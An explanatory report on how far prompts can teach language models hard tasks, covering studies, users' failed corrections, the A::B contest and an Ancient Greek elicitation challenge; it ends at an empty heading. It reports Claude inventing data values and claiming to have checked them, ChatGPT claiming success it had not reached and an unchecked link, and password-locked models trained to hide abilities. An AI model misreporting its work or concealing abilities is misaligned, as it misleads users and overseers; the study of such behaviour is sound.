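# How far teaching a language model in its prompt can improve it on hard tasks, and where that stops working

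## What it means to teach a model in its context

In-context teaching means trying to improve a language model's performance on a task by changing only the text it is given, not its weights. A user states a rule, pastes in a manual, shows a few worked examples or points out a mistake, and the model answers the next question with that text in its context. Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn a hard skill from a prompt or whether the prompt mostly brings out skills the model learned in training. The answer matters to ordinary users, who can write a prompt in minutes but seldom have the data or model access that training requires.

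### Weights, tokens and context

A language model is a program that predicts how a stretch of text continues. It handles text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. For the Claude models, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to the *Glossary* published by Anthropic, the company that makes them. The model writes an answer by predicting one token, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training (billions of them in a large model). Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the weights on an enormous body of text until the model predicts that text well. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on examples of one task. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model.

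The context is all the text the model can read when it answers: standing instructions, documents, the conversation so far, and the part of the answer it has already written. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, compares it to a "working memory", separate from the training data. The comparison is imperfect because the model remembers nothing between turns, so each turn's input includes the whole conversation again. A correction in the third message affects the tenth answer only because it is still in the input.

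The context has a maximum size, called the context window. Claude's current models accept up to a million tokens, or about 2,500 pages at the rate given in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* (about 500 pages for 200,000 tokens). Two pages of rules therefore fit easily. But Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as the context fills, an effect it calls context rot.

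A demonstration is an example input paired with its output. For instance, a prompt might show an English sentence with its French translation before giving the model another English sentence to translate. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes an early way of getting one, in which each demonstration contains a question, the reasoning steps and then the answer, and the model follows the pattern. Many current models write such reasoning without any demonstration. The reasoning takes up room in the context window, and the model can build on it as it writes.

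### What happens to a correction when the conversation ends

Text in the context doesn't change the model's weights, so once the conversation ends and the text is gone, the next conversation begins with the same model as before. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) compares it to working with brilliant interns who forget everything when the meeting is over.

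Memory features let a model use information from earlier chats without changing its weights. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves notes by topic and carries them into later chats, and that the user can read, edit or delete them. ChatGPT can also draw on saved memories and past chats, although OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* cautions that it does not retain every detail. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* advises users to explicitly save anything ChatGPT should always remember. Both products store text and add it to the context of later conversations. A user's correction can reach the weights indirectly, because OpenAI may use personal chats to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on. Any effect would appear only in a later model, after training on a great deal of other material.

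*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model loses when a conversation is removed from its context or summarized. The study generated ten long software-development conversations and tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,146 questions about them, including 154 about mistakes the assistant had made and then fixed. The model answered 93% of these correction questions correctly with the full conversation in its context, and 9% with no context. Coding assistants often handle an overlong conversation by compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a summary. The study imitated this in three rounds, each of which cut the text to a sixth of its length and added about 60,000 tokens of new work, after which the model scored 36%. A model fine-tuned on material drawn from the conversations scored 75% with no context.

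These figures measure retention in simulated conversations, as judged by another model (Claude Sonnet 4). They don't measure whether the corrections were good. One sample correction in the paper wrongly tells the model that Python's standard library has no function called hmac.new(). Recalling a short fact is also much easier than acquiring a skill, so the 93% doesn't show how well a model does with a hard procedure in its context.

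Test-time training, which updates part of a model's weights while the model is in use, falls between prompting and ordinary training. This report does not count it as in-context teaching, since the weights change. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) contrasts it with in-context learning and argues that ever longer contexts will not replace continual learning on long tasks.

### The origin of the idea

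*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term in-context learning for any improvement on a task that comes from the context alone. The paper presented OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Researchers had usually fine-tuned a model for a task on thousands of labelled examples or more. Brown and colleagues instead left the weights unchanged and put an instruction and some demonstrations, typically 10 to 100, into a context window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction ("zero-shot"), 68.0% with one demonstration ("one-shot") and 71.2% with several ("few-shot"). Larger models generally gained more from demonstrations than smaller ones.

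### Bringing out an ability and adding one

The trivia result shows why the word "learning" should be used carefully. A demonstration about one trivia question does not normally contain the answer to the next, so GPT-3 is very unlikely to have learned the missing facts from its prompt. More likely, the demonstrations showed it what sort of answer to give, and the facts came from its weights. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation. To add an ability, the context would have to supply a rule or mapping that the model had not learned in training.

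Brown and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether GPT-3 learned tasks from its demonstrations or recognised tasks it had met in training, and they thought the answer might differ from task to task. They thought it might learn to unscramble words and use made-up words from the demonstrations, but that it must have learned translation in training. Later experimenters measured the two processes separately, calling them task learning and task recognition.

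In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) treated pretraining text as a mixture of many hidden tasks. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a model can efficiently learn those tasks from examples in its context, and their analysis showed that this is more about identifying the task than learning it. The result assumes that the task is part of the training mixture, and the theorem leaves open what happens when it is not. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but reports large-scale experiments in which it generalised poorly to unseen tasks. Meeting the definition therefore does not show that a prompt can teach a model much.

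Scores alone often cannot settle which of the two has happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before any teaching, because the model fails either way. Their remedy, for fine-tuning, is to count how much information training moves from the examples into the weights. They start from the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. At a probability of one eighth the loss is 3 bits, and at one half it is 1 bit. The excess description length is then

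EDL = sum over all training examples of (loss on the example before the model trains on it − average loss of the finished model on new examples).

An example that took 3 bits to encode at first, where the finished model averages 1, contributes 2 bits to the measure. A latent ability may need very little data to surface, while a new one has to be learned. The measure concerns changes to weights, so it does not apply directly to prompts, but the same paper's warning about answer formats does. Learning the format of the answers produces an early burst of improvement that is distinct from gaining a capability. A handful of demonstrations can raise a score the same way, by getting the model to write "B" where it had been writing a paragraph.

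### A grammar small enough to check by hand

To find out whether a prompt has added anything, an experimenter wants a task that training did not supply and whose answers leave no room for argument. Formal grammars come close. A formal grammar is a finite set of rules that fixes exactly which strings of symbols belong to a language. Here is one with two rules:

- S becomes "ab"
- S becomes "a S b"

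A string belongs to the language if we can produce it by starting from S and applying rules until no S remains. For example, the lower rule gives "a S b", and applying the upper rule to the remaining S gives "aabb", so "aabb" belongs to the language. The string "aab" doesn't belong, because each rule adds one "a" and one "b", so the two counts always match. This is a context-free grammar, meaning that each rule replaces one symbol with a sequence, whatever surrounds it.

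A short program can mark every answer right or wrong, so no human or model has to judge. The experimenter can generate endless new strings and make them harder by making them longer. Most importantly, anyone can invent a grammar that isn't in any book or on any website. The two-rule example would be a poor test because it is a standard textbook case that almost certainly appears in a model's training data.

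*In-Context Language Learning* (2024) makes a related case for formal languages. Large models are complex and their training data is often secret, so most researchers had studied in-context learning in small models on simple problems, such as fitting a line, that are far from real language. In the paper's task, a model sees strings from an unknown formal language and must infer the rest. The languages are regular, a simpler class that excludes the "aabb" language because matching the counts at any length takes unlimited memory. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses formal languages to compare prompting with training. Formal languages make clean tests, but they are far from everyday work, and a model that handles strings of symbols well may still do badly with a tax manual.

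### Three checks on a gain

Suppose a model fails at the "aabb" language, a user explains the rules, and the model then gets the next few strings right. To see whether the gain carries over to new instances, the user can test the model on strings they never mentioned, including longer ones, since it could get the short ones right by copying the examples. De Wynter's results are discouraging because accuracy varied even between formally similar tasks.

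A model that has learned a rule from its prompt should still perform well when the surface form changes, such as when "a" and "b" become "x" and "q" or the rules are reworded, because the task is the same. If the score collapses, the model was relying on something other than the rule. De Wynter's evidence is more mixed on this point. As the number of examples grew, the style of the prompt and the linguistic features of the input stopped making much difference, but the models remained sensitive to shifts in the distribution of the data, especially with chain-of-thought prompts.

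One way to check whether a model has learned something is to remove every trace of the lesson and see whether the ability remains. In-context teaching can never pass this strict check, though training can, because with fixed weights the model goes back to exactly what it was before. Removing the text is still useful for finding out where an ability came from. *CL-bench* (2026) tests models on tasks that experts built around documents with new or very obscure content. Without the documents, GPT-5.1, the best performer on the benchmark at the time, solved 0.9% of 1,000 sampled tasks, so nearly everything it could do with the documents depended on them. A looser version of the check replaces the original text with a summary or a saved note, and the 36% that Dennis and colleagues found after compaction is a result of that kind.

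### Why a lesson fails

A model can still answer wrongly after being given a careful explanation, for several reasons that call for different remedies. The simplest is that neither its weights nor its context contain the knowledge the task needs, as when GPT-5.1 lacked the documents. In that case, adding text that contains the missing knowledge helps.

The knowledge may also be in the model's weights even though the prompt doesn't bring it out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) fine-tuned models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, such a model looks like one that lacks those abilities. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered them in full, which is hard to explain unless the model had them all along.

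A model can also fail because it has too little computation. If it must answer "yes" or "no" at once on whether a string of 200 "a"s and 199 "b"s belongs to the language, it cannot write out a count, however well the user has explained the rules. Brown and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-3, which did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same sense in two sentences. They suspected that the model's one-directional design made it weak at tasks that involve looking back and comparing, or rereading a long passage before giving a very short answer. A chain of thought gives a model more steps to work with, but it cannot supply a missing fact.

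Finally, the model may misread the task, solving a slightly different problem or overlooking a requirement. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) searched the task and its accompanying text for each requirement that CL-bench answers have to meet. It traced 95.5% of the requirements, most of them to an explicit statement, and classed only 0.4% as impossible to derive. Missing information can therefore explain very few of the failures on that benchmark. Misreading is a plausible cause, but the tracing doesn't establish it, because a model may also find a requirement and then carry it out badly. Twelve existing methods brought limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt.

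## User reports of repeated correction that failed

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, users have posted accounts of explaining something simple to a chatbot, correcting it several times and still getting wrong answers. The most useful accounts reproduce the model's replies, so a reader can find the mistake. Others give only the user's judgment that the model failed, and some of these omit the rule the user was trying to teach.

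### ChatGPT and the MIU system

The MIU system is a puzzle from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The player starts with the string MI and rewrites it using four rules:

1. If the string ends in I, you may add a U to the end.
2. You may double everything that follows the M.
3. You may replace III with U.
4. You may delete UU.

This is not a context-free grammar, because rule 1 depends on the position of the I and rule 2 copies the rest of the string, whatever its length. But anyone can check each step by hand.

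*ChatGPTs rather underwhelming performance on a formal problem*, a blog post, describes an attempt in June 2023 to get ChatGPT (the May 24 version) to use these rules. ChatGPT claimed to know the system and listed three rules, all wrong. One allowed it to replace U with UU. After some argument it listed the right four, and the blogger asked it to turn MI into MIUIU.

Two steps are enough. Rule 1 turns MI into MIU. The part after the M is now IU, and rule 2 doubles it to give MIUIU. ChatGPT found the first step but then took seven more:

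| Step | Rule ChatGPT cited | Its result | Legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add U after a final I | MIU | Yes |
| 2 | Replace III with U | MU | No, MIU contains no III |
| 3 | Double what follows M | MUU | Yes |
| 4 | Add U after a final I | MUUU | No, the string ends in U |
| 5 | Add U after a final I | MUUUU | No, the string ends in U |
| 6 | Replace III with U | MUU | No, there is no III |
| 7 | Double what follows M | MUUUU | Yes |
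| 8 | Add U after a final I | MUUUUU | No, the string ends in U |

ChatGPT then said it had reached MIUIU, although its last line was MUUUUU. Step 2 had already made that target impossible to reach, because it removed the only I and no rule can create an I in a string that has none. The same step also turned MI into MU, which is Hofstadter's own puzzle and is impossible under the rules. The number of I's starts at one, and the rules change it only by doubling it or subtracting three, so it can never become zero, as MU requires, or any other multiple of three.

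The correct rules were in the context and ChatGPT wrote out its steps, so missing information and lack of room to work are both poor explanations for its errors. ChatGPT repeatedly applied a rule without checking the rule's condition. The wrong rules from earlier in the conversation may have contributed, since they were still in the context. Steps 4, 5 and 8 each add a U to a string that already ends in U, which the abandoned rule about replacing U with UU would have allowed. A new conversation that opened with the four correct rules would have been a fairer test.

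The author found that ChatGPT usually got a single rewriting step right but made mistakes on anything longer. The author ends the post by asking whether a model like ChatGPT can learn the real rules of such a system at all.

### Failures with the full data in the context

A commenter called EvanHayley reported that Claude couldn't work out "harmonic inverses of music chords according to a simple rule", even with the complete table of values and repeated correction. The comment appears under *Claude doesn't want to die*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from March 2024, the month Anthropic released Claude 3. It is undated but was online by February 2025. EvanHayley mentions a transcript but doesn't post it, and doesn't give the rule or the version of Claude.

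"Harmonic inverse" could mean several things. One rule of this kind numbers the twelve notes from C = 0 to B = 11 and replaces each note n with 7 − n, adding 12 if the result is negative. The chord C–E–G has the numbers 0, 4 and 7, which become 7, 3 and 0, the notes of C minor. If EvanHayley's rule was like this, the task was to look up three or four entries in a table of twelve. A model that fails at that has the information but isn't using it properly. However, the table may have contained a mistake, or the model may have given a correct answer under another name (note 3 is both E flat and D sharp). It's impossible to tell which happened without the transcript.

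*Working on version 3 of my Cara 100*, a post on Bill Cara's blog, reproduces some of Claude's replies. The user had uploaded a clean data file, but Claude invented values instead of reading them from it, and assured the user that it had checked the data. After several corrections and apologies, the user told Claude to write a prompt that would prevent the problem, and Claude produced a list of mandatory rules about data integrity. The user was hardly teaching Claude anything, since "use the numbers in the file" is not a difficult idea. Claude failed to carry it out, and repeating the same idea more sternly gives a model little new information.

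### The letters in "strawberry"

In August 2024 many people shared screenshots of chatbots miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collects several. The novelist John Scalzi said he told a chatbot that there are three and worked with it until it agreed, but got the wrong number when he asked again in the same thread. In an exchange that Kit Eaton reported in the magazine *Inc.*, ChatGPT answered two, and the user spelled out the word and counted the r's aloud. ChatGPT called this a clever way of splitting the word but said there were still only two.

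Language models have trouble with letters because a token usually covers several of them. A model can use the word "strawberry" correctly without its input showing the spelling. This limitation explains a wrong first answer better than it explains the later ones, because by then the user in Eaton's exchange had typed the letters separately.

A reader's comment under the same post suggests that the model in Scalzi's thread may have accepted the correction without counting the letters. GPT-3.5 first gave this reader an answer of one r, then changed it to two, three, and so on up to seven with a little prodding. The model's agreement with Scalzi was therefore weak evidence that the correction had worked, and asking the question again, as Scalzi did, was a much better test. By then the context contained the right number, but also the wrong answers and the argument about them.

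Another reader, however, got the right count from ChatGPT that same week, and a third found that it got "raspberry" and "loganberry" right. By February 2025 OpenAI's o3-mini-high passed the strawberry test, according to a group of linguists and cognitive scientists who were otherwise very critical of it. That model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, so it can spell the word out. The question had also become famous by then and may have entered the training data. Either way, the improvement came with a new model, not from users' corrections.

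### Linguists test o3-mini-high

The critics were Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), who first published their results as *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure are Not Represented by o3*. Their main criticism was that o3 failed to generalise basic phrase structure rules, which describe how words group into larger units. For example, a sentence can consist of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Linguists often write these rules as context-free grammars. The model also had trouble with "Escher sentences", such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine until one tries to work out what they mean. When the researchers asked for sentences that were unacceptable in meaning or in syntax, it failed to distinguish the two.

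Murphy and colleagues' tests are better evidence than a screenshot. In the journal version of their paper, which has "ChatGPT" in its title instead of "o3", they report rerunning all the prompts several times through OpenAI's API and give basic accuracy scores. They also published the prompts and the model's responses, so others can repeat the tests on newer models.

Their conclusion is far broader than their evidence. They argue that deep learning is hitting a "resilient wall" in composing meanings from parts that more computing power will not readily overcome. But they tested only one small model, o3-mini-high, which is o3-mini set to reason for longer. The full o3 was not yet available when the first version of the paper appeared. They also tested what the model could do when asked, so the results don't show what it could do after a good explanation.

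Other linguists got a different result from o1, a slightly older OpenAI model. Gašper Beguš of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues gave several models sentences to analyse. Jason Pohl, writing for the University of California, describes one test with the sentence "Eliza wanted her cast out", which could be about expelling a person or removing a plaster cast. Another tested recursion, the nesting of phrases inside phrases. In an example from BCS's *Can AI understand language like humans*, o1 recognised that in "unidentified flying objects", "flying" modifies "objects" and "unidentified" modifies "flying objects". It drew the structure and then correctly extended it with "recently sighted". Most of the models failed such tests, but Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that one of them analysed language much as a graduate student in linguistics would. The two groups used different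 questions, so both results can be right. Together they are evidence against a single limit on grammar that applies to all language models.

### What users do when a correction fails

Individual complaints seldom show how good the user's corrections were. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, asked about this directly in half-hour interviews with 16 people. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities, and five were not, including school teachers and retired people. The most common complaint, from 10 of the 16, was that the chatbot gradually lost track of the original goal. Several had run into the same behaviour as in the strawberry threads. One said that even after a repeated request "it apologized but repeats the same answer". Another said that after two or three rounds of feedback the model began reworking its earlier answers instead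 of looking for a new approach.

The interviews also showed problems with how users taught the model. Users often typed the same request again, which one put down to "sheer laziness". When they did give feedback, it was often as vague as "Improve the flow". Some knew an answer was wrong but found it hard to explain why. One stopped giving feedback once the model had got basic things wrong more than twice, and another abandoned a task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. Some inexperienced users hadn't realised they could correct the chatbot at all. So a user who reports having "tried everything" may have tried one explanation several times. This could account for many of the vaguer complaints, but it doesn't explain the MIU or strawberry failures, where the user's instructions were precise.

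Sharma and colleagues also built a version of ChatGPT with added prompts and tools to help people explain what they wanted. In a test with 20 participants, people gave more frequent and better feedback with it than with the ordinary interface. This result covers only the users' feedback. Later experiments on correction address whether better feedback makes the model's answers correct.

Failure rates are hard to estimate from large collections of real chats because users rarely give feedback in them. In one such dataset, which Sharma and colleagues cite, only 38,992 of about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, or roughly 4%, contained user feedback. The other 96% were not all successes. The interviews suggest that many dissatisfied users leave or fix the answer themselves.

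*I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis, examines what happens when users keep arguing with a chatbot about its mistakes. It uses WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Erdal picked out 24 exchanges in which the user noticed a mistake and pursued it over several turns, and analysed excerpts from six in detail. Some users stated the correct fact, and others tested the chatbot with questions whose answers they already knew. Some asked whether it had made something up, or just complained.

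The thesis takes its title from a user who wanted the driver page for an Acer laptop. ChatGPT kept supplying web links that didn't work. When the user told it that it was "wrong again", it suggested that the link might have changed since it last checked, although it had never checked anything. Erdal calls this "performative accountability", meaning that the model produces what looks like an explanation because the user has asked for one. A model has no record of why it wrote an earlier answer, so its account of its own mistake is just more predicted text. The same is true of the apologies in the data-file case. A user who bases the next correction on such an explanation may be fixing a problem that doesn't exist.

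The correction in the laptop case had little chance of working. By replying "Wrong again", the user told ChatGPT that the link was bad but gave it no way to find a good one. If the right address was in neither the weights nor the context, the model could only guess again. In the MIU conversation, by contrast, the context contained everything the model needed.

### Claude and the Lattice programming language

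By contrast, *Teaching an LLM a Language It Has Never Seen* (April 2026) reports that Claude could fluently write Lattice, a programming language designed by the report's author. According to the author, Lattice is newer than Claude's training data, and the only material about it was the author's own code, handbook and blog posts. Claude also wrote a 4,955-line compiler for Lattice in Lattice itself. A compiler translates programs into instructions a machine can run, and this one has to handle every construct in the language, so a few wrong steps like ChatGPT's with MIU would have broken it.

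Lattice has unusual rules. Each value in a running program is either changeable or frozen. The command `freeze(counter)` makes `counter` unchangeable, and `thaw(counter)` returns a copy that the program can change. Some commands have no close equivalent in any mainstream language, such as `bond`, which makes one value freeze when another does.

Claude had far more help than the ChatGPT user gave in 2023:

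- Much of Lattice looks like Rust, a popular language that is well represented in training data. The author estimates that this resemblance gets Claude through 80% of Lattice.
- Claude could open the project's files whenever it needed them. They included a 38-chapter handbook with a formal grammar, example programs and 815 test files.
- An interpreter, written in the language C, could already run Lattice programs. It raises an error when, for instance, a program tries to change a frozen value, so mistakes of that kind don't stay hidden.
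- Claude had written most of this material itself in earlier sessions, under the author's direction.

The author overstates the compiler's novelty by presenting it as having no prior art. The project already contained a parser for Lattice, written in C, and a list of the instructions the compiler had to produce, and the general design of compilers is textbook material. Claude succeeded in expressing all of this in an unfamiliar language, but much of the job was adapting what it knew or could look up.

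Claude wrote the parts of Lattice that resemble Rust correctly on the first attempt, and needed one or two examples for new constructs built on familiar ideas. It needed an explicit description of the most unusual features and never used them unprompted. It also sometimes fell back on habits from other languages. It occasionally wrote the Rust equivalent instead of `anneal`, Lattice's construct for changing a frozen value in place. It also tried to send changeable values between parts of a program that run at the same time, which Lattice forbids and languages such as Go allow. The author reports that Claude adjusted when corrected.

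So a prompt can supply rules that training did not, and a model can follow them through thousands of lines of code. This directly answers the blogger's 2023 question, though Lattice draws heavily on Rust. The report doesn't isolate which kind of help mattered most, and its author, proud of the project, had reason to dwell on what worked. A stricter test would give Claude the same kind of handbook for a language with unfamiliar syntax, which the author expects to be much harder.

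### How much one report can establish

A transcript like the MIU one shows that a particular model failed on a particular prompt, but not how often that happens. Chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can work in one conversation and fail in the next. If a prompt works half the time and a thousand people each try it in three separate conversations, about 125 of them will see it fail every time (½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛) and could honestly report that it never works. People with a complaint are also more likely to post. Erdal's sample is similarly slanted by design, because it was collected by searching for users reporting trouble and for runs of apologies from the chatbot.

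Repeated failures to correct a model within one conversation are weaker evidence that prompting can't teach it the task than failures in new conversations, because the wrong answers stay in the context and may influence later ones. Few users in these reports describe trying a better explanation in a new conversation and comparing the results.

Claims that a model will never manage a task have a particularly poor record. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a recurring pattern in which critics declare a task impossible for language models and the next version does it. Its example is the writing of Gary Marcus, one of Murphy's co-authors. The strawberry question followed this pattern within six months. The MIU conversation used a model from May 2023, so its failure can't be used to predict what a model from late 2026 would do with the same four rules.

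One user can try only a limited number of prompts, so it is harder to find out whether a better one would have worked with the same model. In the A::B and Ancient Greek contests, members of the public could try their own prompts.

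## Two public contests to find a prompt that works

User reports don't show whether the same model would have succeeded with a better prompt. Two contests invited the public to find prompts that worked. In April 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin offered $10,000 for a prompt that would get a language model to solve a small rewriting puzzle, and an entrant produced one within two days. In April 2026 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, asked for a prompt that would get Claude Opus 4.6 through a beginner's exercise in Ancient Greek, but nobody won with that model.

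### The A::B puzzle

Taelin introduced the puzzle on Twitter as one that "GPTs will NEVER solve". By "GPTs" Taelin meant all language models built on the transformer, including Claude. Taelin wrote that most children could learn the puzzle in a minute, and took the models' failure as proof that they cannot reason at all outside their training data. *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, a prediction market, quotes the post in full.

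Taelin, in *GPTs dumb*, defines four symbols, `A#`, `#A`, `B#` and `#B`, and four rules for rewriting neighbours:

- `A# #A` disappears
- `B# #B` disappears
- `A# #B` turns into `#B A#`
- `B# #A` turns into `#A B#`

Two neighbours react only if their # signs face each other. If the letters are the same, both symbols vanish, and if the letters differ, they swap places. Taelin's example starts from `B# A# #B #A B#`:

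1. `A# #B` swaps, which gives `B# #B A# #A B#`.
2. `B# #B` vanishes, which gives `A# #A B#`.
3. `A# #A` vanishes, which leaves `B#`.

A reader can check an answer quickly by treating each letter as its own kind of bracket, with `A#` opening and `#A` closing. Matched brackets vanish. The unmatched closing brackets end up to the left of the unmatched opening ones, and each group keeps its original order. In the example, both A's match, the first `B#` matches `#B`, and one `B#` is left over. Applying the rules in a different order gives the same result.

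The puzzle in the original post had only seven symbols, and many readers took that one instance as the challenge. In *A::B Prompting Challenge*, Taelin apologised and called the original statement "absolutely wrong", since models could obviously solve seven-symbol instances. There are only about 16,000 of them (4⁷), few enough to list with their answers in a long prompt. The contest used random twelve-symbol instances, and there are almost 17 million of those. Each takes at most 36 steps to solve, the number needed when six symbols all have to swap past six others.

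An entry was a prompt of up to 8,000 tokens, which could contain anything, including code, papers and worked examples. Entrants could choose any public transformer model released before the contest, but nobody could fine-tune it on the puzzle. The model had up to 32,000 tokens to work out each answer in a single reply, without running code or using the internet. To win, a prompt had to solve 45 of 50 instances.

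### How entrants beat it

*Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, a news digest, reports that the best models solved only about 10% of instances at first and that entrants passed 90% within 48 hours. Taelin announced that the challenge "has been beaten" and named the winner as Bob, known on X as @futuristfrog. The announcement doesn't give the model or the exact score, but winning required at least 90%. A commenter on the prediction market credited Opus, meaning Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model. Another found the solution "comically long and verbose" for such a small problem.

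A score of 45 out of 50 may be partly luck. A prompt that works 80% of the time would score that high about once in twenty tries, and entrants could submit as many prompts as they liked. But the win wasn't just luck, because other people's prompts did nearly as well. Taelin had also offered $2,500 for the cheapest prompt that solved at least 10 of 12 instances of varying difficulty. An entrant called choltha won it with Claude 3 Opus, using a prompt that was essentially the work of another entrant, aniemerg. The twelve answers cost $2.76 in total and averaged under 1,300 tokens, out of the 32,000 allowed. An entrant called ismellpillows reported 11 out of 12 with GPT-4.

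These prompts gave the model a procedure for applying the rules. They didn't need to explain the rules better, because the original post had already stated all four and worked through an example. One complete prompt, by janniks, in *HVM Prompt #5*, shows how elaborate the entries could get. Its score is unknown, but it shares some methods with the entries that succeeded.

The prompt first has the model rewrite the puzzle in other characters, with a musical note in place of # and a shaded block in place of each space. The model then cuts the string into pairs and, for each pair, writes down which rule applies. A fifth rule, "keep", covers pairs that don't react. After rewriting the pairs, the model moves the cuts along by one symbol and does the same again, then moves them back, until nothing changes. Applied to Taelin's example, with the original symbols, the method goes like this:

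| Pass | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from the start | (`B# A#`) (`#B #A`) `B#` | No change |
| Cuts moved by one | `B#` (`A# #B`) (`#A B#`) | `B# #B A# #A B#` |
| Cuts moved back | (`B# #B`) (`A# #A`) `B#` | `B#` |

This procedure is closely related to odd-even sort. The model never has to search a string for the next place to apply a rule, because it handles every pair in turn. After the instructions, the prompt gives four long worked examples and then promises a $200 tip. Its demonstration of the new characters mistakenly turns `#B` into the equivalent of `B#`.

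choltha's winning prompt also went through the string pair by pair, and numbered the symbols. Each symbol kept its number from one step to the next, which probably made it harder for the model to drop one while copying. ismellpillows renamed the symbols. Meta-Sean (2024) wrote the rules as a computer function and asked Claude to act as that function, after telling it to "surpass your limits right here right now".

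Nobody tested these ingredients separately, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. A single attempt weakly suggests that renaming the symbols helped. A commenter on the prediction market suspected that the models' tokenizers split strings like `A# #B` awkwardly, so they replaced the four symbols with the letters A, B, C and D. They also added a few instructions, and GPT-4 made only one mistake.

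### What the A::B result says about teaching

The winning prompts worked on random instances that their writers had never seen, which is one important sign that the gain was real. There were too many possible instances for a few examples to have given the answers away. The prompts also dealt with the fault that made ChatGPT fail at the MIU puzzle in 2023, when it applied rules without checking their conditions. They required the model to name a rule for every pair, which made it check the condition each time.

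The same kind of prompt did much less for weaker models. choltha tried for some time to get Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller and cheaper model than Opus, to solve 10 of 12 instances, but gave up because it made too many mistakes. Another programmer put the rules into a simulated computer program and tried it on two Mixtral models, open models from the French company Mistral. Both models often rewrote pairs such as `A# A#`, to which no rule applies. So the procedure helped only models that could already carry out a single step reliably. A limit of 4,096 tokens on the length of an answer also caused three of the four failures in an entry that solved 8 of 12 instances.

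The prompt writers devised the method, and the model only followed it. The same is true of a child who learns long division, and following a stated procedure on new cases is a useful skill. But Taelin's wider claim was about models working out how to solve new problems, and a model that needs several thousand tokens of instruction for a four-rule puzzle hasn't shown that it can devise the method itself.

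Before the contest ended, Taelin said that a win was possible but would not settle the general question. Taelin expected that no transformer would ever solve twenty-symbol instances without running code, because these can take 100 steps. The contest never tested strings of that length, so it can't show whether the prompts would have worked on longer strings.

### Filan's Ancient Greek exercise

Filan had taken up Ancient Greek, was using Claude Opus 4.6 to answer textbook exercises, and noticed mistakes that a week of study was enough to spot. One exercise has short sentences about letters and words, with gaps to fill from a list. On 7 April 2026, Filan published it as a contest, asking people who knew no Greek to get Opus 4.6 to complete it correctly.

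Filan named this the "unsupervised elicitation challenge". It was "elicitation" because Filan believed Opus 4.6 already had the knowledge, and "unsupervised" because the entrants couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Filan's *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (2026) explains that the contest was meant to imitate a hard version of AI alignment, in which people need an AI to do something it can do but they cannot check. Researchers also study elicitation without labelled answers by training models, but Filan wanted a prompt. Entrants could paste in every Ancient Greek textbook or have Claude teach them the language, but they weren't allowed to tell Claude the answer.

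The hard part was the accents. Ancient Greek words can carry an acute (ί), a grave (ὶ) or a circumflex (ῖ), and the accent can change with the neighbouring words. The exercise depends on two rules. The first is that an acute on a word's final vowel becomes a grave when another word follows. For example, Ἑλληνικός ("Greek") becomes Ἑλληνικὸς in Ἑλληνικὸς λόγος ("Greek word").

The second rule applies before ἐστιν ("is") and εἰσιν ("are"), and has three cases:

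- If the word before has a circumflex on its final vowel, nothing changes, as in Ἡρακλῆς ἐστιν ("it is Hercules").
- Otherwise, the word before takes an acute on its final vowel if it can. It can if it already has one there, or if its second-to-last vowel has no acute. So νῆσος ("island") becomes νῆσός ἐστιν.
- If it can't, the verb takes the acute on its own last vowel, as in λόγος ἐστίν. That acute becomes a grave if another word follows.

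One sentence in the exercise reads "Α καὶ Β ___ εἰσιν" ("A and B are ___"), and the blank needs the word for "letters", γράμματα. Its second-to-last vowel has no acute, so the second case applies and the answer is γράμματά, with a second accent. In several failed entries, the model wrote plain γράμματα, even though its context included the correct form in the same construction, γράμματά εἰσιν, in the next sentence of the exercise.

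Filan gives two reasons for thinking that Opus 4.6 knew the rules. First, it corrected the accents when Filan prodded it, though this took several rounds and Filan had to know when to stop. Second, and more convincingly, it got all the accents right when Filan translated the passage into English and asked it to put the passage back into Ancient Greek. The model could apply the rules when writing Greek but failed to apply them when filling gaps in existing Greek text.

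### Why nobody succeeded with Opus 4.6

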